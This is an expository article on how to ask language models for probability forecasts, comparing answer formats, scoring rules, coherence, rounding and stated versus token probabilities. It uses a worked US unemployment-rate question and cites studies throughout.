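# Elicitation formats for probability forecasts from language models

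## Forecasts, answer formats and three tests of quality

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Weather services issue them for rain and economists for recessions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also produce a forecast when given a question about the future and perhaps some news articles. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one system that does this, describes the convention for yes/no questions. A forecast of 1.0 means the event is certain to happen, 0.0 means it is certain not to happen, and a value such as 0.3 means the evidence favors one answer but does not settle the question.

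*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a paper on a forecasting benchmark, argues that counting correct yes-or-no answers, though simpler, is a poor way to measure a forecaster because future events are partly random, unlike whether a photograph shows a cat. This is why forecasting platforms almost always ask for probabilities.

In recent comparisons, the best model forecasters performed close to the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). People still took the top four individual places, but the team gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found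 several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, which the institute acknowledges. The best model forecasters are mostly specialized systems, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind them.

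Anyone who asks a model for a forecast has to choose an elicitation format, which is the form of both the question and the answer. The model can answer with a number, a count out of many similar cases, a distribution over possible values, a word such as "likely", or a choice between bets.

### One question in five formats

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the unemployment rate monthly. According to its report *The Employment Situation* (2026), released on 4 December, the rate was 4.0% in November, after 4.1% in October and 4.2% in September. A forecaster could be asked whether the rate for December 2026, due on 8 January 2027, will be above 4.0%.

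The question names a fixed level, rather than asking whether the rate will be "higher than in November", because the January release will also revise the last five years of seasonally adjusted figures, including November's. The answer depends on the seasonally adjusted rate as the Bureau first publishes it. The Bureau rounds to one decimal, so "above 4.0%" means 4.1% or more. In November, 6.868 million people were unemployed in a labor force of 170.505 million, which is 4.03% before rounding. The question is close, because with the labor force unchanged, about 38,000 more unemployed people would raise the published rate to 4.1%, and the number of unemployed people fell by 200,000 between October and November.

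Suppose a forecaster puts the probability at 35%. Here are the question and a matching answer in each format.

| Elicitation format | Question | Answer that fits 35% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct number | What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the US unemployment rate for December 2026 will be above 4.0%? | 35% |
| Frequency format | Imagine 100 months that follow a month like November 2026. In how many of them is the unemployment rate above 4.0%? | 35 out of 100 |
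| Distribution, as a binned forecast | Divide 100% among these values for the December rate: 3.8% or lower, 3.9%, 4.0%, 4.1%, 4.2% or higher. | 8%, 20%, 37%, 23%, 12% |
| Distribution, as a quantile forecast | What is the lowest figure that the December rate has at least a 10% chance of not exceeding? A 50% chance? A 90% chance? | 3.9%, 4.0%, 4.2% |
| Verbal label | Which word best describes the chance that the December rate will be above 4.0%: impossible, very unlikely, unlikely, even chance, likely, very likely or certain? | Unlikely |
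| Bet format | You gain 2 points if the December rate is above 4.0% and lose 1 point if it is not. Do you accept? | Yes |

The direct number, the frequency format and the binned forecast carry the same information about this event, since the last two bins add up to 35%. The other answers carry less. The three quantiles in the table show only that the probability is between 10% and 50%. A verbal label needs a table that turns words into numbers, and it isn't obvious whose table to use. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the answers with norms that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from studies of people.

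The forecaster's answer to the bet puts a bound on their probability. If p is the probability of the event, accepting has an expected gain of 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third. In general, a bet that gains r points or loses 1 breaks even at p = 1/(r + 1). The break-even point is 33.3% at r = 2 and 40% at r = 1.5, so a forecaster who accepts the first bet but refuses the second has a probability between those two values, provided they care only about expected points.

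### Why equivalent formats give different answers

People usually don't have a figure like 35% in mind until somebody asks for one. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) notes in passing that people turn fuzzy beliefs into exact numbers or actions imperfectly, that the way of asking influences the result, and that the numbers do not obey the rules of probability. For example, a survey that offers only multiples of 10 forces a respondent who would say 35 to choose 30 or 40. A listener may take "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the speaker intended. And someone who dislikes losing may turn down a bet that they think is slightly in their favor, which makes the probability inferred from the bet too low.

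Language models have a similar problem, but for a different reason. A model computes its answer from the whole text of the prompt, so a prompt about a bet and a prompt about a percentage are different inputs. The model need not settle on one probability first and then translate it into the requested form.

To test how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments) and asked each model 16 questions about every case. Some questions asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision under one of three framings with identical payoffs: act if the probability exceeds a stated threshold, act given that a missed event is a stated number of times as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet at stated odds. For example, a threshold of 33.3%, a miss twice as bad as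 a false alarm and a bet at 2 to 1 all call for the same action. The weaker models still switched from refusing to acting at different points depending on the framing, and often required a higher probability before they would bet. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best of them, a single stated probability also gave over 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder could extract from all the other answers together.

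That is encouraging for anyone who asks a strong model for a direct number, though the study covers three areas and does not show that the stated numbers were accurate. Small changes to the answer scale can also matter, at least in a modest model. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) used the open model Qwen3-14B to imitate survey respondents on retirement and savings. The model's numerical answers bunched around focal points when it had to pick from 0, 10, 20 and so on, and spread out more smoothly when it could give any number from 0 to 100. The averages were too low on both scales. These were survey answers rather than forecasts, but a forecast given as a direct number also uses a 0–100 scale.

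### Accuracy: the Brier and logarithmic scores

If two formats produce forecasts of 35% and 45% for the same event, we can judge which is better in several ways. The most obvious is accuracy, or how close the forecast is to what happens.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, use 0.25 as the score of an uninformed forecast, because a forecaster who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

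The Brier score has the useful property that honesty pays. Let the true probability be p and let the forecaster report q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for reporting q instead of p. It is zero only when q = p, which is why the score is called strictly proper. If the true chance of a rate above 4.0% is 35%, a forecaster who reports 35% has an expected score of 0.2275, and one who reports 50% has an expected score of 0.25. A scale in steps of ten percentage points, which forces 35% up to 40%, adds only 0.0025, so by this measure a coarse format does little harm to forecasts near the middle of the range.

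The logarithmic score treats forecasts near 0% and 100% quite differently from the Brier score. It is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Lower values are again better, and the score is also strictly proper. The 0.7 forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 99% scores 4.6 and one of 99.9% scores 6.9. The score grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. The two scores also weigh errors on rare events differently. Reporting 1% when the truth is 2% adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, the same as reporting 50% when the truth is 51%. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds about twenty times as much as the second. This probably matters to someone forecasting bank failures, but someone forecasting next month's unemployment rate can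 mostly ignore it.

Both scores reward truthful forecasts, but they are not interchangeable as training signals. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained one base model with five proper scores as rewards and got forecasters with different performance profiles. The difference between the logarithmic and Brier versions persisted in a repetition with three random seeds. These results come from one model and one set of news questions, so they may not generalize. Proper scores also exist for whole distributions.

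Calibration is one part of accuracy, though people often mistake it for the whole. A forecaster is calibrated if events they put at 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If 50 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another gives 80% to half of the events, of which 40 happen, and 20% to the other half, of which 10 happen. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16, because the forecasts also separate likely events from unlikely ones. A format that pulls every answer toward the middle can therefore do well on a calibration chart while losing information about which events are more likely.

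### Coherence and stability

Accuracy can't be measured until the outcome is known, which in the running example is 8 January, but coherence can be checked immediately. A set of forecasts is coherent if it agrees with the rules of probability. If a model gives 35% for a December rate above 4.0% and, in a separate conversation, 40% for a rate above 4.1%, at least one of the numbers must be wrong, since every rate above 4.1% is also above 4.0%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives an election example of the same error, with a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least one point and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least five. It calls such incoherence "the rule rather than the exception" when the model is asked each question separately.

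Forecasts can be coherent, meaning that they break no rule of probability, and still be badly wrong. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150% and answers every related question accordingly. Andrews and Sarkar also compared the accuracy and coherence of 15 models. They gave each model the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, one question at a time, for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next trading day. They measured incoherence as arbitrage profit, the gain per unit staked that someone betting against the forecasts could guarantee. It varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157.

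The p(1 − p) term probably accounts for much of that narrow range, since next-day stock returns are close to unpredictable and even an ideal forecaster would score badly on them. The two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence is therefore some evidence of accuracy when comparing models, which is useful before outcomes are known, but it is weak evidence about any particular forecast.

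Stability is how little a forecast changes when someone repeats the question, rewords it or adds irrelevant context. An unstable forecaster can still be accurate on average. Suppose the true probability of a December rate above 4.0% is 35%, and a model returns 25% half the time and 45% the other half. The average is right, but each answer's expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than that of a 35% forecast, and a user deciding whether to take the 2-to-1 bet would refuse it at 25% and accept it at 45%.

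Repeating an answer faithfully does not make it coherent either. GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, gave identical answers in all five runs to 95% of the questions, yet its forecasts allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1% of the stake on 48 of the 100 combinations of stock and day. Rounding could account for only a small fraction of that. The model was also less steady than the repetition suggests. When Andrews and Sarkar added an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, most of the remarks they tried raised the arbitrage profit significantly, in some cases by an order of magnitude. The remarks must therefore have shifted the answers. Even an equal rise in all 14 answers would raise the profit, because the 14 include the opposite of every event, and the probabilities of an event and its opposite would then add up to more than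 100% if they had added up to 100% before.

A heavier rewording can make forecasts less accurate. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave a dozen models questions from Metaculus in two forms, as direct questions and as requests for a fictional script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event after it has happened. Both prompts included the same news articles. With the script, the Brier score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 0.1352 to 0.1985, and the model lost more than half of its advantage over a forecaster who always answers 50%. The open model Qwen3-235B did slightly better with the script, 0.1871 against 0.1923, but the difference was well inside the margin of error. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be less affected by the fictional framing, but a user would have to try more than one wording to find out.

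## Asking for a single probability

Few people ask for a forecast as a fictional script. Most ask for a direct number, and they still have to choose how to word the question, which scale to offer, whether the model should reason first, and how to get the number out of the reply. Here is a prompt that makes these choices for the unemployment question:

> Estimate the probability that this event happens: the US unemployment rate for December 2026 is above 4.0%.
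>
> The seasonally adjusted rate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first release, due on 8 January 2027, decides the outcome. The Bureau rounds to one decimal, so 4.1% or more means that the event happened and 4.0% or less means that it did not.
>
> Today is 5 December 2026. The rate was 4.2% in September, 4.1% in October and 4.0% in November. (Add any news or data here.)
>
> Think through the evidence first. Then give the probability as a percentage above 0% and below 100%. Do not round to a multiple of 5 or 10 unless that is your best estimate. Below 2% and above 98%, use at least one decimal.
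>
> End with one line in exactly this form: Probability: NN%

### Wording the question

The prompt states the rule that decides the outcome, because a model that counts 4.04% as "above 4.0%" is forecasting a different event. It also asks for the probability of the event rather than the model's confidence in its answer. A model that answers "No" with 80% confidence gives the event a 20% probability, so a program that stores the 80 records the probability that the event won't happen.

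Once the question is clear, ordinary changes of wording seem to matter little. The best evidence comes from an October 2025 experiment in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes its questions from prediction markets, where people trade on whether events will happen. The researchers gave five models 100 events and compared their default request for a probability with seven alternatives. Three were rewordings: a shorter prompt, a longer one, and one that Grok 4 had rewritten. The fourth averaged the forecasts from the default and the three rewordings. In the fifth, the model gave separate probabilities for Yes and No, which the researchers combined. In the last two, the model answered Yes or No ten times instead of stating a probability, and the share of Yes answers became the forecast. One of these two gave more weight to answers the model was more confident in.

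Each cell below gives the Brier score and then the expected calibration error. The calibration error is calculated by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities, finding the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Lower is better for both.

| Way of asking | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Scout |
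| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 0.165 / 0.020 | 0.166 / 0.036 | 0.173 / 0.046 | 0.186 / 0.117 | 0.196 / 0.153 |
| Shorter | 0.162 / 0.021 | 0.172 / 0.036 | 0.169 / 0.035 | 0.180 / 0.102 | 0.192 / 0.134 |
| Longer | 0.160 / 0.028 | 0.166 / 0.039 | 0.172 / 0.040 | 0.178 / 0.124 | 0.199 / 0.164 |
| Rewritten | 0.159 / 0.016 | 0.167 / 0.027 | 0.172 / 0.039 | 0.176 / 0.123 | 0.195 / 0.167 |
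| Average of the four | 0.160 / 0.024 | 0.165 / 0.032 | 0.170 / 0.043 | 0.177 / 0.117 | 0.192 / 0.142 |
| Yes and No combined | 0.158 / 0.023 | 0.164 / 0.031 | 0.165 / 0.028 | 0.180 / 0.101 | 0.203 / 0.140 |
| Ten votes | 0.239 / 0.071 | 0.231 / 0.110 | 0.241 / 0.071 | 0.238 / 0.115 | 0.267 / 0.129 |
| Ten weighted votes | 0.181 / 0.046 | 0.201 / 0.067 | 0.189 / 0.050 | 0.205 / 0.091 | 0.214 / 0.125 |

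Rewording the prompt changed no model's Brier score by more than 0.010, roughly the statistical uncertainty in each score. GPT-5 had the best Brier score in every row where the models stated a probability. However, the benchmark's prompts include the latest market prices, which models can use whatever the wording. Wording might affect the same models more on questions that nobody trades.

The combined row is ½(p + (1 − n)), where p is the stated probability of Yes and n the stated probability of No. If a model gives 40% to "above 4.0%" and 70% to "not above 4.0%", the combined forecast is ½(40% + 30%) = 35%. A model may overstate the probability of whichever event the prompt names. If it does so by the same amount both times, the errors cancel in the average.

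Calibration improved for four of the five models, which *LLM-as-a-Prophet* interprets as evidence that models are overconfident toward Yes. This evidence is weak, because the shorter prompt improved calibration almost as much with a single question. Averaged over the five models, the calibration error fell from 0.074 to 0.065 with the combination and to 0.066 with the shorter prompt. The average Brier scores were 0.177 for the default, 0.174 for the combination and 0.175 for the shorter prompt. Asking for both probabilities is harmless and shows whether they add up to 100%, but 100 events are too few to show that it makes forecasts more accurate.

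### The scale and the number of decimals

Researchers have asked models for probabilities on very different scales. Andrews and Sarkar requested a number between 0 and 1 to four decimal places. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) used a scale from 1, "extremely unlikely", to 10, "extremely likely". The lowest answer on such a scale converts to 0% or 10%, depending on the method, and neither is useful for an event with a 1% chance. Lu cites research by Mellers and colleagues in which typical human forecasters favored multiples of 10%, while superforecasters were the most likely to use single percentage points.

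Models asked for confidence on a fine scale may still use only a few round values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Between 89% and 97% of the confidence figures were multiples of 5. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up at least 78% of its confidence figures. The pattern persisted on unusual scales. When the range was 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the figures were still multiples of 5. Dai and Wang suspect that models favor round numbers partly because those numbers are common in training text.

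The answers also clustered near 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did. The models answered most of these questions correctly, so high confidence was natural. Many forecasting questions ask about things that probably won't happen, so forecasts would likely cluster near 0 in a similar way.

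Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. Each step is 5 percentage points, so the scale loses little of the detail that the models were using. For every model, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on this scale than on the 0–100 scale, although the gain was small for GPT-5.2, whose efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95. An efficiency of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as it could.

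*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), a single-author preprint from November, reports an experiment on smaller scales that gives a reason for caution. The experiment tested whether an unfamiliar scale stops models from copying numbers out of the prompt, using problems whose answers can be calculated. For example, if a condition affects 10% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, a person who tests positive has a 50% chance of having the condition. A model that answers 90% has probably copied that figure from the prompt.

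In this experiment, called P1, four models answered 16 such problems, twice each, on scales of 0–100, 0–13 and 0–15. When the prompt gave its figures as percentages, 40 of the 128 answers on the 0–100 scale repeated one of those figures, compared with one on the 0–13 scale and two on the 0–15 scale. But the average distance from the correct probability was 6.8 percentage points greater on both smaller scales than on the 0–100 scale. When the prompt gave its figures as counts, the distance was 8.2 points greater on the 0–13 scale and 11.5 points greater on the 0–15 scale.

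The drop in copying may also be smaller than it seems. Jhang's second measure, which expressed answers on all scales as percentages and allowed a small tolerance, showed no significant change. Some models may have converted the copied figure to the new scale. In an earlier, exploratory round, small scales looked promising for one model, Qwen3-8B, whose average error was 21 points on 0–13 and 33 on 0–100. In the preregistered experiment, which averaged over four models, the result was the opposite.

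Dai and Wang's result and Jhang's can both be right. Confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones if the numbers are in the right order, even when they are inaccurate. Jhang measured how far each number was from the truth, and a model answering on an unusual scale has to convert its estimate as well as make it (35% is 4.55 out of 13). Forecasts need accurate numbers, so Jhang's measure is more relevant to forecasting, though it was applied to worked problems rather than forecasts. Until someone repeats the comparison on real events, percentages are the safer choice.

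### When rounding matters

Rounding a forecast to the nearest multiple of 5% moves it by at most 2.5 percentage points. This raises the expected Brier score by the square of that error, which is at most 0.000625 and averages about 0.0002 if the forecasts are spread evenly.

The loss from rounding a forecast to the nearest 5% is tiny compared with the differences between forecasters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving them no information beyond the question. On the questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, four Claude models, now superseded, scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The gap of 0.009 between the best and worst of these four is about 14 times the largest possible loss from rounding.

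Near 0% and 100% the answer depends on the score. The table shows how much an inaccurate report adds to the expected score.

| True probability | Reported | Added to Brier score | Added to logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 40% | 0.0025 | 0.0053 |
| 0.2% | 1% | 0.000064 | 0.0048 |
| 0.2% | 5% | 0.0023 | 0.043 |
| 0.2% | 0% | 0.000004 | infinite |

The Brier score barely penalizes a report of 1% when the true probability is 0.2%, but the logarithmic score penalizes it nearly as much as a 5-point error in the middle of the scale. The logarithmic score is probably closer to what matters to someone buying insurance. A 1% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000, and a 0.2% chance is an expected loss of $2,000, so a buyer who trusts the rounded figure could pay five times as much as they should.

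The last row shows the reason for ruling out 0% and 100% in the prompt. Rounding 0.2% down to zero gives a better expected Brier score than rounding it up to 1%, but about one such event in 500 happens, and then the logarithmic score is infinite. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, uses a prompt that similarly forbids the agent to give 0 or 1 unless the outcome is truly impossible or certain, and requires it to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7. A prompt can also warn against round numbers, as one of the 38 prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) did. Such a warning may not achieve much, since the habit of giving round numbers was hard to change in Dai and Wang's experiments.

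Some researchers limit the forecasts afterwards instead. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) moves every combined forecast below 5% up to 5%, and every one above 95% down to 95%, so that the logarithmic score stays finite. There is another argument for limits, which is that the recorded outcomes may contain mistakes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) works through a toy case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the forecaster knows them, and a share η of the outcomes is recorded wrongly. If t is the lower limit and 1 − t the upper one, the expected logarithmic score is

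½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t).

The expected score is lowest when the limit is t = 2η/(1 + 2η), where η is the share of outcomes that are wrong. If 2% of outcomes are wrong, the best limit is 3.8%, and it improves the expected score by only 0.0008. A limit of 5% is best when 2.6% of outcomes are wrong, which seems high for carefully checked questions.

A limit of 5% works poorly for rare events. When the true probability is 0.2%, it adds a penalty of 0.043 to the expected score (see table). A sensible compromise is to store the model's answer as given and apply a much smaller limit, such as 0.1%, only when computing the logarithmic score.

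### Reasoning before the answer

A model writes its reply from left to right, so a number at the start can't depend on reasoning that comes after it. Reasoning can affect the number only if it comes first, either in the visible reply or in the hidden reasoning that many recent models do before they reply.

How much reasoning before answering helps depends on the task. In a later experiment, Jhang's four models were off by an average of 5.05 percentage points when they answered probability problems directly, and by 0.76 points when the prompt had them work through the arithmetic first. There has been no such gain on forecasting questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compared its default prompt with one that led models through an explicit chain of reasoning, using 12 model configurations. The change in Brier score ranged from an improvement of 0.019 for Grok 4 to a worsening of 0.014 for Llama 4 Scout,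 and none of the differences was significant. Extra reasoning effort also made little difference. On the full set of 1,367 events, GPT-5 scored 0.184 at high effort and 0.188 at minimal effort, each with a margin of error of about 0.006.

This is probably because a probability problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas more reasoning can't supply the data missing from a question about next month's unemployment rate. Asking for the reasoning is still useful because it lets the user see whether the model misread the question or missed a fact.

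### Getting the number out of the reply

A program usually reads the number, so the reply needs a fixed format. The last line of the prompt above is based on one that Jhang used. *AlphaBet* is stricter and accepts only a small block of structured data with one entry for Yes and one for No. Requiring a percent sign is worthwhile in any format, because a bare "1" could mean 1% or certainty.

If the program can't read some replies, and the missing questions are harder or easier than the rest, the model's score is misleading. The size of this effect can't be known without checking. In the study by Li and colleagues, unreadable replies cut one model's sample from about 1,500 recent questions to 1,152. The loss probably did little damage there, because a constant forecast equal to the base rate scored 0.217 on the remaining questions and 0.216 on the full set.

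One alternative is to record unreadable replies as 50%, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does in a study of how models update beliefs. Fewer than one in 1,000 answers there were unreadable, and a forecast of 50% always has a Brier score of 0.25, so the rule can't have mattered. If 23% of replies failed, as for the Claude model above, the same rule would raise an average Brier score of 0.19 by about 0.014, more than the gap between the four Claude models. It's better to ask again, as Jhang did, allowing one retry and keeping the first valid answer.

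### Stated numbers and the probability of "Yes"

A language model can also provide a probability without being asked for one. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt is "Will the December rate be above 4.0%? Answer Yes or No", the probability of the token "Yes" looks like a forecast. *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (Sicilia, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a study of predicting how negotiations end, calls this an implicit forecast and a stated number a direct forecast.

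Other tokens, such as "Probably", also receive some of the probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* therefore rescales the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" so that they add up to 1. With 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.60 for "No", the rescaled forecast is 0.33. The paper uses this method only for models that do not reason first. For those that do, it uses the probability the model states. This makes sense because a reasoning model has usually reached its answer by the time it writes "Yes" or "No", so the token's probability is close to 0 or 1.

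The 0.33 in this example may differ from the number that the same model would state. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) explains why by distinguishing two tasks. Distribution estimation aims to reproduce how often each outcome occurs in the data, while response prediction aims to give the best single answer. Suppose the true chance of a rate above 4.0% is 35%. A good distribution estimator should put 35% on "Yes". A good response predictor should put 0% on "Yes", because always answering "No" is right 65% of the time, while answering "Yes" at random 35% of the time and "No" otherwise is right only 54.5% of the time.

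In pretraining, language models learn to match the distribution of a huge body of text. Later stages train them on good responses to instructions and reward outputs that people or programs rate highly. The probability a finished model assigns to "Yes" reflects both kinds of training, and Wagner and Abend argue that neither kind yields the probability of the event. Even a model trained only to match text would give the frequency of words in text, which need not match the frequency of events in the world. In their example of a coin that favors heads, models tend to write "heads" more often than the coin's bias warrants, a good predictor always answers "heads", and only a stated probability estimates the bias itself. They conclude that, unless someone trains a separate estimator, the sound method is to have the model report the probability in its answer.

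This argument about what the numbers mean doesn't show that stated numbers are accurate. The Prophet Arena experiment offers a partial test. When a provider does not reveal token probabilities, one can approximate them by asking repeatedly and counting the answers, as the ten votes do. In the table, ten votes scored much worse than a stated probability for all five models, and Llama 4 Scout's score of 0.267 was worse than answering 50% every time.

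*LLM-as-a-Prophet* attributes the higher Brier scores from voting to the coarseness of ten votes, which can only give multiples of 10%, but this can't explain the whole increase. If the long-run share of "Yes" votes equaled the stated probability p, using ten votes would add p(1 − p)/10, or at most 0.025, to the expected Brier score. The actual increases were between 0.052 and 0.074. The votes must have favored one side more heavily than the stated probabilities did, as one would expect from models that try to give the best answer.

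Older evidence for stated numbers comes from factual questions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of confidence in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2. Stated confidence usually had the lower calibration error. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 with stated confidence and 0.078 with a probability estimated from ten sampled answers. Reasoning step by step before answering did not improve calibration. These models are now old, and later results are more mixed.

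Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that whether stated confidence or token probability performs better can depend on how one measures token probability. They took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they computed its token probability. When that text was the bare question, token probability ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 57% of the time, compared with 70% for stated confidence. When it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer, token probability did so 76% of the time. The choice of text also reversed which method was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

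*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions and found the two methods about equally well calibrated in English. In African languages the stated numbers were worse, with a calibration error of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for the other method.

These studies all test whether a model's confidence tracks the correctness of its answers to factual questions. Forecasting differs because there is no answer to recall, and for forecasts the Prophet Arena result clearly favors the stated number. The case for token probabilities is stronger when the model has been trained on real outcomes. Sicilia and colleagues fine-tuned small models to maximize the log probability of "Yes" when the event happened and of "No" when it did not. This is training on the logarithmic score, which pushes the probability of "Yes" toward the chance of the event. The resulting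 7-billion-parameter models did better than open models ten times their size that had not had this training. Someone using a commercial chatbot as it comes can't train it this way, so the stated number is the better choice.

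## Asking how often out of many similar cases

The frequency format expresses a probability as a count, such as 35 out of 100 similar cases. It comes from psychology, where people solved some probability problems much better with counts than with percentages. With a language model, "using frequencies" can mean presenting the evidence as counts, asking for the answer as a count, or telling the model to start from how often similar events have happened. Whether it helps depends on which of these the user does.

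Here is the unemployment question with each change. The figures for past months are invented.

| Change | Prompt | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence as counts | Of 100 past months like this one, the unemployment rate rose in 20. New claims for unemployment insurance went up in 14 of those 20 months and in 26 of the other 80. Claims have gone up this month. What is the probability that the December rate will be above 4.0%? | 35% |
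| Answer as a count | Imagine 100 months that follow a month like November 2026. In how many of them is the unemployment rate above 4.0%? | 35 out of 100 |
| Past frequency as the starting point | How often does the unemployment rate rise from one month to the next? Start from that frequency, adjust it for the current situation, and give the probability that the December rate will be above 4.0%. | 20%, adjusted to 35% |

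The evidence in the first row takes little work to use. Claims went up in 14 + 26 = 40 of the 100 months, and the rate rose in 14 of those 40, which is 35%. In percentages, the same evidence is that the rate rises in 20% of months, that claims go up in 70% of the months when it rises, and that they go up in 32.5% of the other months. The solver then needs Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

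0.20 × 0.70 / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.325) = 0.14 / 0.40 = 35%.

A common mistake is to ignore the 20% (the base rate) and answer something close to 70%. This mistake is harder to make with the counts, because 14 and 26 already reflect how rarely the rate rises.

Asking for a count makes the model choose which months to treat as similar to November 2026, though it adds no evidence. These could be all months on record, only those with low unemployment, or only those that followed two falls in a row, and each group may give a different answer. The group is unclear from a bare "35 out of 100", so it is better to name it in the question or ask the model to name it.

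Telling the model to start from a past frequency asks it for a fact that the prompt may not contain, and the model may misremember it. The user can avoid this by looking up the frequency and putting it in the prompt. For the unemployment question, the right figures are the rates as the Bureau first published them, since the first release decides the outcome. (Past frequencies can also affect the coherence of a model's answers to related questions, which a later section covers.)

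### Why counts help people

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage published the best-known result in 1995. They gave people problems such as working out the probability of a disease from a positive test. People reasoned correctly about 16% of the time when the problems used percentages and about 46% of the time when they used counts. The versions with counts also asked for the answer as a count, so the experiment combined two of the changes in the table.

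*Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations* (Araya, 2025) describes a similar study of schoolchildren. Fourth- to sixth-graders couldn't solve such problems when the figures were given as probabilities. When the figures were given as counts, performance improved steadily with grade, and the sixth-graders did as well as adults who had been given probabilities.

In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that asking for counts instead of percentages reduced errors in judging how often two things are both true. A man can't be more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Yet 65% of respondents gave the higher figure to the combination when asked what percentage of men in a health survey fitted each description. Only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description.

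Psychologists have disagreed about the reason ever since. Gigerenzer and others think human minds evolved to learn from countable events, so counts suit them better than percentages. Araya describes a related idea, the "individuation hypothesis", that people reason best about whole objects.

The rival explanation is that counts make it clear which group is part of which and leave less arithmetic to do. Well-chosen percentages can do the same. "Claims went up and the rate rose in 14% of months; claims went up and the rate did not rise in 26%" leaves the same calculation as the counts did, 14/(14 + 26). Later experiments by Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez, and by Steven Sloman and colleagues, found that people also did better with wordings that made the groups clear without describing repeated events. Gigerenzer's side replied that some of these wordings were effectively counts.

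The two explanations in this dispute lead to different predictions for language models. If counts help by simplifying the arithmetic, a model that already does the arithmetic correctly has little to gain from them.

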